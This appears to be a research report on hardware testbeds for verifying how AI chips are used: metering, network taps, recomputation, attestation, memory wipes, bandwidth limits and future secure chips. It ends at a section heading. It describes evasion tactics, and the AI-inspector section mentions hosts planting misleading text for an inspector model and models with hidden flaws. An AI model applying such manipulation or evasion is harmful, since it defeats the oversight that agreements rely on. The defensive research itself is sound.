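# Shared AI hardware testbeds for verification research

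## What a verification testbed is and why one is wanted

A verification testbed is a set of AI chips, servers and network equipment on which researchers build tools for checking how someone else uses AI hardware, then try to defeat those tools. Most of the tools are still designs or early prototypes. Governments and companies may one day want to make agreements that depend on them, and a testbed lets researchers find out beforehand whether the tools would be reliable.

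In one of the simplest such agreements, two governments or two companies would agree that certain data centres will only run AI models and not train new ones. Each gains from the limit as long as the other keeps to it, but might gain more by cheating alone, so neither will take the other's word. Neither will let the other's engineers read its files, because they hold trade secrets and perhaps state secrets. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank that proposed a national programme of testbeds in August 2026, includes a limit of this kind among the mock agreements it would like teams to practise on. "Inference and not training" is also the first example claim in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, an essay by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that builds verification equipment.

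Training produces a model. Software passes very large amounts of text, images or other data through a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and changes the weights slightly after each batch so that the model's predictions improve. Inference is the use of the finished model. A user sends a question and the chips compute a reply, leaving the weights unchanged. The same chips can do both jobs, so a visitor can't tell which job they are doing by counting the machines. Reinforcement learning, now a major part of building a model, combines the two. The model produces many attempts at a task, and software then adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Much of that work is inference, so the parties would have to decide beforehand whether to classify it as training or inference.

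These chips are AI accelerators, which are built for the arithmetic of training and inference. NVIDIA's H100 is a common example. The term "accelerator" here includes the chip's memory and circuit board. A server is a single computer, which in AI data centres often holds eight accelerators alongside ordinary processors. A rack is a cabinet that holds several servers with their power supply and cabling, and some newer racks are designed to work as one machine. A cluster is a group of servers or racks connected by a network fast enough for them to share one job.

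IFP estimates that these units cost from hundreds of thousands of dollars for a single state-of-the-art server, to over $3 million for a rack-scale system, to perhaps tens of millions for an ideal prototyping cluster. The rules that verification would serve concern even larger systems. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, covers only uses of thousands of accelerators over several months. Any affordable testbed will therefore be much smaller than the systems it represents.

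### Claims, and why someone has to attack the tools

In an arrangement like the one above, the host is the party whose hardware is being checked, and the inspector is the party checking it. Under a reciprocal agreement, each side plays both roles. The claim is the statement the inspector wants to check, such as "this cluster ran only inference this month". Verification means establishing whether the claim is true without having to trust the host. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, lists a wide range of claims that might need checking, about the properties of a training run, the results of safety tests, the uses of a deployed model and the quantity of computing power. It adds that the checking must not compromise the security of the AI system or the owner's proprietary information, which makes the problem much harder.

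Some claims are much harder to verify than others. The claim that a cluster is serving one particular model, already tested for dangerous abilities, is fairly well defined. At the other extreme, IFP imagines a rule that allows reinforcement learning only for making a model better aligned with human intentions, and concedes that such a rule may be impossible to verify even in principle. Amodo notes that some tools serve several claims while others fit only one, and asks governments and companies to say which claims they care about most. A testbed built before they answer will have to support work on a range of claims.

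A power meter is a simple example of a verification tool that needs a testbed. Suppose the inspector installs one on the cluster to tell training from inference. According to IFP, training tends to draw more total power and to produce large peaks, because thousands of accelerators work in step, while the power used by inference can be lower and more even. Early evidence suggests that telling the two apart may be trivial when nobody is trying to hide anything. But a host that wanted to cheat could shape its training to look like inference or interfere with the meter, and IFP calls it an open question whether the method would still work. To find out, researchers have to run real training on real accelerators, try to disguise it, and measure how much the disguise slows it down, since a disguise that makes training ten times slower may not be a great threat to the agreement.

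Other tools are much harder to fool but need far more computing. In November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released a prototype called FlashProve, built with collaborators at the universities EPFL and MIT and the company StarkWare. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the software produces a cryptographic proof that a specific model generated a specific reply. Checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word) takes about 17 seconds. In the team's test of a 400-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, producing proofs took about 72 times as much computing per chip as ordinary serving. At that rate, a host that proved one reply in a hundred would need roughly 70 per cent more accelerators.

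Even if proofs required no extra computation, they would leave much of the inference-only claim unchecked. A proof links a reply to a model, so it would not detect chips that are secretly training and sending no replies. Anthropic says only that such proofs "could contribute to a toolkit" for checking compliance with limits on the pace of AI, as quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026). The product would also still need outside scrutiny. The FlashProve team proved its protocol sound with a proof assistant, a program that checks formal mathematics, but does not guarantee that the paper, the formal version and the running code all match.

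### Four undertakings that share a vocabulary

People in the field use the word "testbed" loosely. IFP uses it to mean hardware for the early phases of development. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs what Amodo also calls an adversarial testbed, although its instrumented racks sit inside a research cluster and a government-funded red team controls the test plan. (A red team is a group paid to try to defeat a system and find its weaknesses before an opponent does.) Both kinds of testbed are worth having, but a good result means something different in each. People often discuss two more ambitious projects alongside them.

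On a prototyping testbed, only the equipment is at risk. A team can cut a cable, feed a meter false readings, load altered software onto an accelerator or ruin a server, and start again the next morning. The work produces either a component that works on the bench or a clear idea of why it does not. In this report, "testbed" alone means any hardware set aside to build, attack and measure tools, and "prototyping testbed" means the early kind described here.

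An attacked pilot installs equipment that has moved beyond bench testing on machines in a working cluster. The cluster's ordinary jobs are messier than those a developer would write for a demonstration, and its operators will object if the new devices slow the jobs down. A red team tries to get a false claim past the equipment. If the red team fails, that is evidence that the devices resist attack, limited by the time, money and access the team had.

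The project to build a fully verifiable data centre aims to show that meters, network devices, secure chips and checking software can work together in one facility, on the most demanding AI workloads, at a price an operator would accept. IFP recommends this project separately because components that pass individual tests may still not achieve this when combined. IFP expects a series of pilots before a complete prototype. It also distinguishes the project from a data centre built for maximum security against theft. The two aims conflict because some verification devices give spies and disloyal insiders another target.

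In a real agreement, unlike in any of these, the host has a strong reason to cheat, may have an intelligence service to help it, and may own accelerators it has never reported. Baker and colleagues therefore divide verification into two tasks: checking that declared uses of computing power comply with the rules, and checking that no undeclared uses exist, whether in known or hidden data centres. A device attached to a declared server cannot detect a hidden data centre. IFP gives that task to intelligence agencies, which would use satellite images, human sources and records of chip sales, and says that technical checks can only work if the parties are already confident that no large unreported data centres exist. Even perfect testbed results would therefore cover only part of the verification a treaty needs.

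### How the field arose

Amodo dates the field to 2020, when researchers from OpenAI, Google Research, and several universities and think tanks published a paper a month before OpenAI released its language model GPT-3. They wanted specialists in computer security, hardware and cryptography to use their existing skills to make claims about AI development checkable.

Several long studies then set out what an inspector might do. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) described ten methods, from satellite images and whistleblowers to chips that report their own unauthorised use. For each method, they gave an example of how a cheat might evade it and, where they could, a precedent from another field. They thought the methods that depend on special hardware might need further research, and left red-team exercises to future work.

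Two reports from July 2025 appear to disagree about how far off the tools were. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), published at Oxford, found on deliberately pessimistic assumptions that many international agreements could be verified without speculative advances in technology, some of them with existing hardware. Baker and colleagues, drawing on the literature and 18 expert interviews, were also hopeful about the long run. They described six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside the chips, two kinds of monitoring device outside them, and three that rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work). But they warned that the chip and device layers would probably be open to circumvention until research had made substantial progress, and that nobody had yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies.

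The two positions are compatible. A method can need no scientific breakthrough and still not exist as a device that an engineer can install in a rack, let alone one that has withstood a year of attempts to fool it. Nearly all of the outstanding work that Baker and colleagues list requires hardware. It includes manufacturing suitable network devices and sensors, building small clusters that both sides can physically secure, running pilots and paying red teams.

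This engineering backlog gained some political urgency on 28 July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which over 1,300 of them signed. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and institutional tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" AI development once AI systems carry out much of it themselves. They worry that AI systems will soon do most or all of the research that produces their successors, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to manage the dangers. IFP later assessed the letter and found some empirical support for the claim that full automation is close. It thought the claims about risk and remedy were harder to measure, and complained that "pacing" could mean almost anything.

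The letter made verification pressing because governments would have to use blunter measures without it. IFP argues that if states wanted a reliable agreement today, they would probably have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut data centres down, and "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, reached much the same view in December in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, which holds that the tools are not ready to deploy and that their value is in letting data centres switch back on under a treaty. This is a stronger argument for testbeds than the general one that trust is good. A blunt agreement needs little new equipment, but one that stops training while leaving hospitals, firms and ordinary users with their AI services needs a way to tell the two uses apart, as with the inference-only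 cluster discussed earlier.

IFP says that "by some optimistic measures" barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification. It names no source for the number, so it is best read as a rough order of magnitude, though Perrigo (2026) also described "a small group of engineers" in the TIME article *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*. IFP says the field is neglected because the work has no clear commercial return to attract industry and often needs infrastructure too expensive for a single university laboratory.

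There are four views on what to do about this. Supporters of a national consortium want shared prototyping clusters soon. Others want independent attackers to test equipment in running clusters. A third group wants a testbed that rival states can jointly trust. Sceptics expect testbeds to settle little, partly because, as War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* warns, every gain in assurance may expose more secrets. The groups disagree about whether results from a few servers hold for a large data centre, who may use the hardware, open it up and publish what they find, and whether a rival would believe a test it took no part in.

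## What each verification method needs from the test hardware

The eight verification methods below differ widely in what they need from a testbed. Some can be tested on rented machines. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026), for example, used NVIDIA chips from two cloud companies and unmodified software. Other methods require an engineer to splice an optical cable, replace a server's operating system or load altered firmware (the low-level software built into a device), none of which ordinary cloud customers are allowed to do. For most of the eight methods, this kind of access is harder to find than the chips.

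### Power and utilisation metering

The inspector attaches a meter to the electricity supply of a server, a rack or a whole hall and records the power draw many times a second. Software compares the record with traces from known jobs and classifies each period as training, inference or idling. Utilisation metering adds readings from inside the server, such as how busy each accelerator is, how much of its memory is in use, and its clock speed and temperature.

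Some of these readings are more trustworthy than others. The inspector can own the electricity meter, but the utilisation figures usually pass through software that the host controls. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the chips' timing and memory behaviour to try to detect when an owner switches them to training without disclosing it.

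Even an accurate power meter gives only coarse information about a workload. A permitted model draws much the same power whether it is writing advertisements or planning a cyberattack, and a forbidden model of similar size may draw about the same amount. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, Cankaya argues that aggregate figures, such as the split between training and inference, reveal too little to catch covert development, and asks for evidence of every individual job.

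The disguise test described earlier needs permission to run any training code and several servers on a fast network, because a single machine would not reproduce the peaks of a large training run. Researchers would record the slowdown, how much disguised training the meter misses, and how often it misclassifies genuine inference as training.

### Network taps with recomputation

A network tap can supply the job-by-job evidence that a meter lacks. In the system Cankaya's overview describes, the inspector's taps sit on every cable between a group of servers and the outside world. As a user's question goes in and the reply comes out, the tap computes hashes of the data. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the data changes, and nobody can feasibly work back from it to the contents. The inspector receives only the hashes. The host keeps the data and a manifest of which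 stretch of traffic belonged to which job. If the host rewrote its records later, they would no longer match the hashes.

Later, the inspector picks hashes at random. The host must feed the matching data into a small, isolated group of computers inside its own building. These computers reassemble the messages, re-run the declared job on the declared model and compare the result with the recorded reply. Only a short, agreed verdict leaves the room. If the host can't produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check outright. If the re-run gives a different answer, the parties have to find out whether fraud or a fault caused it.

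The taps record only the traffic that crosses them. A host could train a model inside the group of servers without sending anything out, so the method relies on catching the results when they eventually leave.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a tap for the edge of a data centre. Neither side has to trust the other's electronics, because simple glass splitters in the fibre let the host watch everything the inspector's device sends. The device also overwrites spare fields in network messages and adjusts their timing, since either could carry hidden data. A basic test is whether the device can keep up with a single 100-gigabit link, which is typical at a data centre's edge and carries millions of packets a second, without delaying or losing traffic. The designers expect a small team to need a few months to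 build a demonstration unit. They have published a specification, but according to Cankaya's overview, nobody has yet built the message-rewriting part in fixed circuitry, which a treaty would probably require. The cables between servers are faster, and Amodo is studying whether passive splitters will work reliably at those speeds.

#### Getting the same answer twice

Recomputation depends on an honest host getting the same answer twice, which AI systems often fail to do. The chips round each intermediate sum, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. The order depends on the type of chip, the software and the number of requests the server is processing together. A tiny difference can make the model choose a different word, after which the two replies diverge. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model gave 80 different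 replies to the same input in 1,000 runs, although the software always chose the word with the highest score.

DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", measures this noise and tolerates a certain amount of it. At each step a language model gives every possible next token a score. The software adds a random number to each score and chooses the token with the highest total. If the host and inspector start from the same seed, they generate the same random numbers, so any disagreement comes from the model's scores. The inspector runs the host's finished reply through a trusted copy of the model and calculates, for each token,

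δ = z(inspector's token) − z(host's token),

where z is the model's score plus the random number. When the two tokens agree, δ is zero, as it was for over 98 per cent of tokens. It grows as the host's choice becomes harder to explain by rounding. The inspector averages δ over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold, which has to come from honest runs on trusted hardware.

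Karvonen and colleagues tested three models, the largest with 30 billion weights, in nine set-ups each. One was the reference, four were honest variations in chips or software, and four contained a deliberate fault. Each set-up produced about a million tokens. The team scored the method at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Within 300 tokens, it could almost perfectly identify a model whose weights the host had compressed to 4 bits each, a common way to save money that lowers quality somewhat. Subtler faults took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. A second version, which compares compressed snapshots of the model's internal values, needed only two tokens to detect the 4-bit model. But the host has to save those snapshots, and they can't show that the model chose the words in the reply.

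Honest variation caused more trouble than the headline figures suggest. With the largest model, one widely used software library produced so much harmless noise that the team left the library out of the main comparison. Even without it, the standard score could not detect the two smallest faults when the test mixed two generations of NVIDIA chip, the A100 and the H200. Those faults could be detected when the inspector used the same chips and software as the host, or combined the scores differently.

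Cankaya's bit-exact study instead removes the noise. Repeated runs matched to the last bit, even on different physical cards at different cloud companies, when five things stayed fixed: the type of chip, the model's exact weights, the software versions, the way the host had divided the model among chips, and the number of requests in each batch. The exceptions were some compressed models, whose software adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. An inspector who knows the five facts can reproduce the host's arithmetic exactly. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and logging it takes one whole number per step.

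The inspector may not need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates their rounding on an ordinary processor. In one test on part of a 4-billion-weight model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. Exact matching could also expose a host that added undeclared requests to a batch, because the batch size affects the rounding. It would miss some cases, however, because some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results, and in the stage where a model reads its prompt, the differences disappeared above roughly 4,000 tokens.

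DiFR suits an inspector who can't dictate the host's software. Exact matching requires the host to keep good records, but then the host can't blame a mismatch on rounding. Both studies covered only inference on NVIDIA chips. Training adds steps in which the order of addition can vary unpredictably, although developers can choose software that keeps the order fixed. A testbed for recomputation research is more useful with one server of each of several types than with many identical servers.

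### How many checks, and how many false alarms

The inspector doesn't have to recompute everything. Suppose that a share p of the recorded work is not what the host declared, and that the inspector picks n pieces at random. Each pick has a probability of 1 − p of landing on honest work, so the chance of catching at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A 95 per cent chance of catching the host takes about 300 checks if p is 1 per cent, and about 3,000 if p is 0.1 per cent. The number of checks does not depend on the size of the data centre, which makes sampling especially attractive for very large ones. Cankaya estimates that re-running 3,200 replies of typical length a day, for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, would need only about three server processors before overheads. Imitating the chips' rounding would require at least ten times as many.

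The formula holds only if the picks are independent. Cankaya's 3,200 replies come in 50 batches of 64. If a host concentrated its false records in whole batches, the inspector would in effect be making 50 checks, and the chance of catching a 0.1 per cent share would fall from 96 per cent to about 5 per cent. The inspector must also sample from the taps' records, because the host could leave jobs off its own list. The formula also requires that checks always detect false records. If they miss half of them, the inspector needs twice as many checks.

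False alarms make misreporting harder to detect. If 0.1 per cent of checks on honest work fail by accident, 3,000 checks will produce about three false alarms. An honest host would then have a 95 per cent chance of triggering at least one. A perfect check would have the same chance of catching a host that misreports 0.1 per cent of its work. With the false alarms included, that dishonest host would produce about six alarms. If the inspector acted only on six or more, an honest host would still be accused in about one audit in twelve, and the dishonest host would escape nearly half the time. At the 1 per cent false-alarm rate used to score DiFR, 3,000 checks would give about 30 false alarms.

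The parties therefore need to know the false-alarm rate before they sign an agreement, and only tests on real hardware can measure it. A simulation includes only the errors its author thought of. On real equipment, bits also flip in memory, packets go missing, and software updates change the order in which numbers are added, and all of these are more likely in a large data centre. By running one library, Karvonen and colleagues found that it was unusually noisy. Cankaya's overview gives a political reason for the same tests. The system deters cheating less if a cheat can pass off a detected violation as a malfunction, and the agreement will collapse if the inspector treats every malfunction as a violation.

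Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes many honest runs. A team that completes 3,000 checks on honest work without a single alarm can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 0.1 per cent. To show that the rate is below 0.01 per cent, the team needs about 30,000 checks without an alarm, and it may need to repeat them for each combination of chip and software.

### Attestation from trusted execution environments

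Recomputation assumes the host's chips can't be trusted, while attestation relies on a chip's report about itself. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or change, if it works as designed. NVIDIA has offered one on its AI accelerators since the H100.

The manufacturer places a secret key inside the chip. When the machine starts, the hardware hashes the firmware and software it loads. The inspector sends a fresh random number, and the chip uses its key to sign a report containing that number and the hashes. The inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with an approved list. The random number stops the host from submitting an old report. To cover the AI model too, the software must hash the model's weights, which can exceed 100 gigabytes, so loading may take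 noticeably longer.

A valid report is good evidence that a particular chip started with particular software, if the key is still secret. It provides no evidence about chips that never report, and it doesn't show that the approved software is free of flaws. The inspector also has to depend on the chipmaker and its suppliers. Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, or even their own. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey by Ilhan and colleagues that concluded that no single technique for checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Attestation therefore looks more useful between a company and its domestic regulator, who may both accept the same manufacturer, than between the United States and China.

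A testbed for attestation needs servers with protected modes on both the main processors and the accelerators. Researchers must be free to change the firmware, attach laboratory instruments and destroy some of the boards. They also need the chipmaker to supply the correct hashes and technical documents, and to agree in advance on how any flaws will be disclosed. The main result would be a measure of how much money, time and physical access it takes to obtain a valid report for a machine that is running something other than what the report describes.

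### Location checks

A signed reply can also show roughly where a chip is. An inspector's server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the number was sent must come from a chip within 1,500 kilometres. The true distance is usually much less, because light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre, cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to sign. Using servers in several places can narrow the area.

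A host can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer unless something nearer also holds the key. The method can therefore support a claim that a chip is still in a certain region, as long as the key has not leaked. It can rarely establish that the chip is in a particular building, and it can't show what the chip is computing. A chip that doesn't answer may have been smuggled abroad or switched off.

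Checking a chip's location by how quickly it responds to reference servers is one of the cheaper methods to test. It needs a few accelerators at two or more sites, several reference servers and ordinary internet connections between them. The chipmaker may have to add a fast signing function to the firmware. Researchers would measure how delays vary over weeks of normal traffic, how often congestion makes a chip appear to be outside its permitted area when it isn't, and whether a red team with a copied key can answer for the chip from another location.

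### Memory wiping and proof of erasure

A host might hide an undeclared model or half-finished training run in a machine's memory and resume work after the inspector leaves. Periodic wiping is meant to prevent this, and a proof of erasure shows the inspector that the memory was wiped.

The inspector sends a random seed, and the machine expands it into a long series of numbers that fills all of its memory. Each number depends on earlier ones, so calculating one from the middle requires redoing much of the work. The inspector then asks for the contents of random locations, with a time limit long enough for the machine to look up stored numbers but too short for it to recalculate any it replaced with other data. The wipe is secure when q, the number of steps a cheating machine can compute within the limit, is less than γ, the smallest number of steps needed to recreate a missing value.

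Amodo has built an early version of a memory wipe, which samdorey describes in *Memory Wipes*. The engineers first used a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, and wiped over 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of working memory, as well as an attached disk. They then ran tests on a server with H200 accelerators, whose main processor could perform 40.9 million steps a second. With an assumed time limit of one millisecond, a cheat would have time for 40,900 steps, so the engineers set γ at 65,536. By their calculation, filling 130 gibibytes in one piece would have taken 61 hours, because the method discards about 2,000 numbers for each one it keeps. Dividing the memory into small chunks made the wipe far faster. Scaling the results up to one tray of NVIDIA's newer GB200 system gives an estimated wipe time of about 43 minutes. This replaces an estimate in an earlier post that had left out part of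 the security requirement.

Disks are much slower to wipe. A 1-terabyte drive advertised as writing 4,000 megabytes a second averaged about 160 and took over an hour and a half to fill. samdorey estimates that a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of storage would take more than 24 hours, though writing to several drives in parallel might help. The engineers also expect up to a gibibyte to remain unwiped, because the machine needs some software to carry out the wipe. That is enough space for a model with about a billion weights at 8 bits each, but far too little for a leading model. The parties would still have to agree that the unwiped space does not matter.

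A cheat could also store the numbers on a neighbouring server. According to Cankaya's overview, a server can fetch data from another server's memory in one or two microseconds over a fast network. A time limit of one millisecond would therefore stop a cheat from recalculating the numbers, but not from fetching them. To prevent this, the inspector must disconnect the servers or wipe them all at once, and must also account for the memory in network switches.

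A proof of erasure concerns one moment, and it doesn't show what the machine did beforehand or whether a copy of the erased data exists elsewhere. A testbed for this method needs bare servers on which researchers can install their own operating system, several connected machines, and disks they are allowed to wear out. It should measure how long a complete wipe takes, how much memory is left over, and the fastest rate at which any chip in the server could recalculate the numbers.

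### Limits on bandwidth between servers

The inspector places a device on the cables between groups of servers and caps the speed, so that each group can serve users but ordinary training across several groups becomes impractical. Servers that train one model together have to exchange corrections to its weights repeatedly. For a model with 70 billion weights and two bytes per correction, each exchange is 140 gigabytes, which would take about three seconds over a 400-gigabit link and about 19 minutes over a 1-gigabit link. These times are only illustrative, because real systems split and overlap the traffic.

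Inference can run with little bandwidth in and out of a pod, a group of several racks. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) puts a pod's customer traffic at less than 10 gigabits a second, even when each accelerator produces thousands of tokens a second. However, efficient services often use one pod to read prompts and another to write replies, and pass large amounts of data between the two. The bandwidth cap would then have to surround both pods, which leaves more chips free to work together unmonitored.

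A bandwidth cap can't prevent training within one group or slower ways of training across groups. MIRI warns that a cheat could use far less bandwidth with a moderate loss of efficiency. The cap is also useless if data can bypass it through a side channel, an unintended path for a signal, such as radio waves, sound, power lines or the cooling water. Published experiments have sent hundreds of kilobits a second, and sometimes several megabits, along some of these paths.

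MIRI's survey proposes that inspectors tolerate a few kilobits a second and not try to reach zero. At 5 kilobits a second, a host would need over three years to smuggle out a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights. The survey estimates the necessary defences from a standard formula for the capacity of a channel,

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N),

where C is the number of bits per second, B is the range of frequencies available, and S/N is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. To hold a band one gigahertz wide to one kilobit a second, the inspector must keep the hidden signal below about a millionth of the strength of the noise. Metal enclosures and filters weaken the signal, jammers add noise, and sensors and surprise inspections look for the transmitter. The survey puts the cost of parts below 1 per cent of the cluster's price. It is the product of three weeks of reading, however, and nobody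 has yet shown that the complete set of defences works on a running cluster.

Testing the bandwidth cap needs at least two groups of servers, adjustable network switches and a range of training software, including some that communicates rarely. The tests should produce a curve of training speed against permitted bandwidth and show how the cap affects honest inference. Testing the side-channel defences needs enclosures, power filters, sensitive receivers and legal permission to run jammers.

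### An AI inspector that reads secrets and forgets them

The methods so far mostly check what a computer did. Some claims concern what the work was for, such as a promise not to use a model for fraud or mass surveillance. Checking those requires reading the users' messages or the company's code, which the host will not show to a foreign official. An AI model could read them instead.

The two sides would first agree on the inspector model and the exact question. They would load the model onto isolated computers in the host's building, and the host would supply the records the inspector had selected. The model would read the records and give one of a few permitted answers. Both sides would check that nothing else left the room, and then wipe the computers. Arms-control engineers call a device that restricts output this way an information barrier. Cankaya's overview recommends at least three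 separate sets of computers, one trusted by the host, one by the inspector and one by a third party. The sets would release an answer only if they all agreed. The hardware might fit in three racks.

That overview includes two early examples. Hausenloy and Li gave Anthropic's Claude a record of power use, chip activity and temperature, and asked it to judge whether a job was training or inference and how large the model being run was. *Agentic Witnessing* describes a model that reads private files and answers only true, false, unsure or error. Each answer carries at most two bits, so a thousand answers would reveal at most 250 bytes, unless their timing or the pattern of failures carried extra information. The method depends on TEEs to protect the files, which would bring back the problem of trusting the chipmaker.

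Limiting the size of the answer protects the host's secrets but doesn't make the answer correct. The host might plant text in its records that misleads the model, and either side might supply a model with a hidden flaw. Researchers would need computers large enough to run a capable model, one-way network links, and the wiping tools described earlier. They would also need a large set of realistic records, some with known violations. Real company data would be best but hardest to obtain. Researchers would measure missed violations, false accusations, and how many bits a hostile inspector can extract.

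### Features built into future chips

All of the methods above would use existing AI chips. *Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or FlexHEG, would build verification into new ones. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposed mechanisms that could verify how a chip is used and automatically enforce rules agreed on by several countries. The designs would be open for anyone to audit and meant to withstand tampering, even by a state.

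*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a later technical report, describes two main parts: a guarantee processor that checks the accelerator's activity against the agreed rules, and a secure enclosure that protects the equipment from physical interference. It considers options from new software for existing accelerators to custom hardware, weighing security against speed of deployment. For stronger guarantees, it proposes an "interlock" that gives the guarantee processor direct access to the data moving in and out of the accelerator.

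Such a chip could check each operation as it happens, whereas verifiers using a tap or a meter have to infer what took place. But new accelerators take years to reach the market, and older ones would still need retrofitting. Cankaya's overview advises the field to give much lower priority to chips that two rival states could both trust. It notes that researchers have altered a chip's behaviour during manufacture without adding any circuitry, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. An open design lets both sides look for flaws in the plans, but each still has to establish that the finished chip matches them.

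The guarantee processor doesn't exist yet, so researchers would begin with prototype boards. A reprogrammable chip between an existing accelerator and its network connection could stand in for the processor. To move it closer to the accelerator's data path, researchers would need technical details and signed firmware from the manufacturer. They would also need the manufacturer's help to design and produce the final chip. Early tests could measure how much the checks slow the accelerator and how often a red team gets through the enclosure without leaving a trace.

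### Requirements side by side

| Method | Equipment | Permissions needed | Quantity to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and utilisation metering | Several networked servers; meters on servers and racks | Run any training code; alter drivers; fit meters | Missed training, false alarms, and slowdown caused by disguise |
| Network taps with recomputation | Fibre splitters, hashing devices, storage; servers with several types of chip | Splice cables; record all traffic; log software versions and batch sizes | False alarms per check; share of false work recognised; traffic lost or delayed |
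| Attestation from TEEs | Servers with protected modes; laboratory probes; spare boards | Change firmware; damage hardware; obtain the chipmaker's hashes and documents | Cost of obtaining a false report; slowdown |
| Location checks | Accelerators at two or more sites; reference servers | Use or add a signing function in firmware | Spread of delays; honest chips wrongly placed; success with copied keys |
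| Memory wiping | Connected bare servers with disks; a precise timer | Replace the operating system; erase and wear out storage | Time to wipe; memory left over; fastest recalculation |
| Bandwidth limits | Two or more groups of servers; adjustable switches; enclosures, filters and receivers | Reconfigure the network; run jammers legally | Training speed at each limit; harm to inference; side-channel bits per second |
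| AI inspector | Three independent sets of computers; one-way links; labelled records | Use realistic confidential data; inspect and wipe the model | Missed violations; false accusations; bits leaked |
| FlexHEG | Prototype boards; reprogrammable chips; trial enclosures | Obtain interface details, signed firmware and design help from the chipmaker | Slowdown; undetected tampering |

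## The case for shared prototyping clusters run by a national consortium

Researchers who want to cut into, reprogram or ruin AI hardware face the obvious difficulty of obtaining it. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), published on 6 August 2026, nine days after the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, sets out IFP's 23 recommendations to US policymakers, several of them on verification. It describes access to advanced AI hardware as a major bottleneck to rapid prototyping and adds that no organisation has a mandate to make sure verification tools are ready if governments need them soon.

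Their remedy is the AI Verification Consortium (AIVEC), a partnership of government, industry and philanthropy. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, would lead it with industry. AIVEC would set goals and deadlines for what its members want to be able to verify, track progress, fund research teams and inform diplomats. It would also coordinate the testbeds. AI companies and the largest cloud providers would donate hardware, the partners would agree on specifications, and teams from government, industry and nonprofits would get direct access to the hardware so they could prototype, tamper with and break components.

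The strongest part of IFP's case is this promise of direct access, which most verification methods need and ordinary cloud rental doesn't provide. Private projects are unlikely to offer it to outsiders. Amodo is already building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of H200s, but a firm with one rack has little reason to lend it to people who may damage it.

### What a shared cluster would cost

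IFP publishes no itemised budget with the hardware prices quoted earlier. The illustrative budget below covers a modest testbed over three years. Its server and rack prices fall within or near IFP's ranges, and everything else is an assumption.

| Item | Assumption | Three-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| Working servers | 6 at $300,000, with several types of chip | $1.8 million |
| Spare servers to damage | 2 at $300,000 | $0.6 million |
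| Rack-scale system | 1 at $3 million | $3.0 million |
| Switches, taps, meters, enclosures | 15% of the hardware above | $0.8 million |
| Engineers | 6 at $250,000 a year | $4.5 million |
| Space, power and cooling | $300,000 a year | $0.9 million |
| Total | | $11.6 million |

If companies donated all the servers and the rack, they would cover $5.4 million, or just under half. AIVEC would still need about $2 million a year in cash, mostly for the engineers who restore a machine after one team replaces its firmware and before the next team arrives. Seven more racks, with their share of switches and meters, would bring the total to about $36 million, excluding extra power and staff. That is in line with the tens of millions IFP suggests for an ideal cluster.

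Whether one testbed would be enough depends on how many people want to use it. IFP's figure of barely 50 people in the field may be low, or may count only specialists. FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, reports in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) that over 100 researchers and engineers came to a one-day meeting on AI verification in May, though many may mainly do other work. If the field has 50 to 100 people in teams of five, there are 10 to 20 teams. Several teams could use separate servers at once, but if they took equal turns with the whole rack, each would get between two and a half and five weeks a year. That is too little use to justify a rack for each team, and it also falls far short of the "unimpeded" testing that IFP promises.

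In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the proposals written for the blog Noahpinion, Fist, Khan and colleagues say that any measure should impose low costs or bring clear benefits even if automated AI research and its dangers prove unlikely. A testbed of this size meets the cost condition because the sums are small by the standards of AI spending. It might also be useful without a treaty. IFP suggests that companies could use verification to adopt precautions together that none would pay for alone, such as proving to one another that they had not trained their models on dangerous virology data.

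### Prizes for well-defined problems

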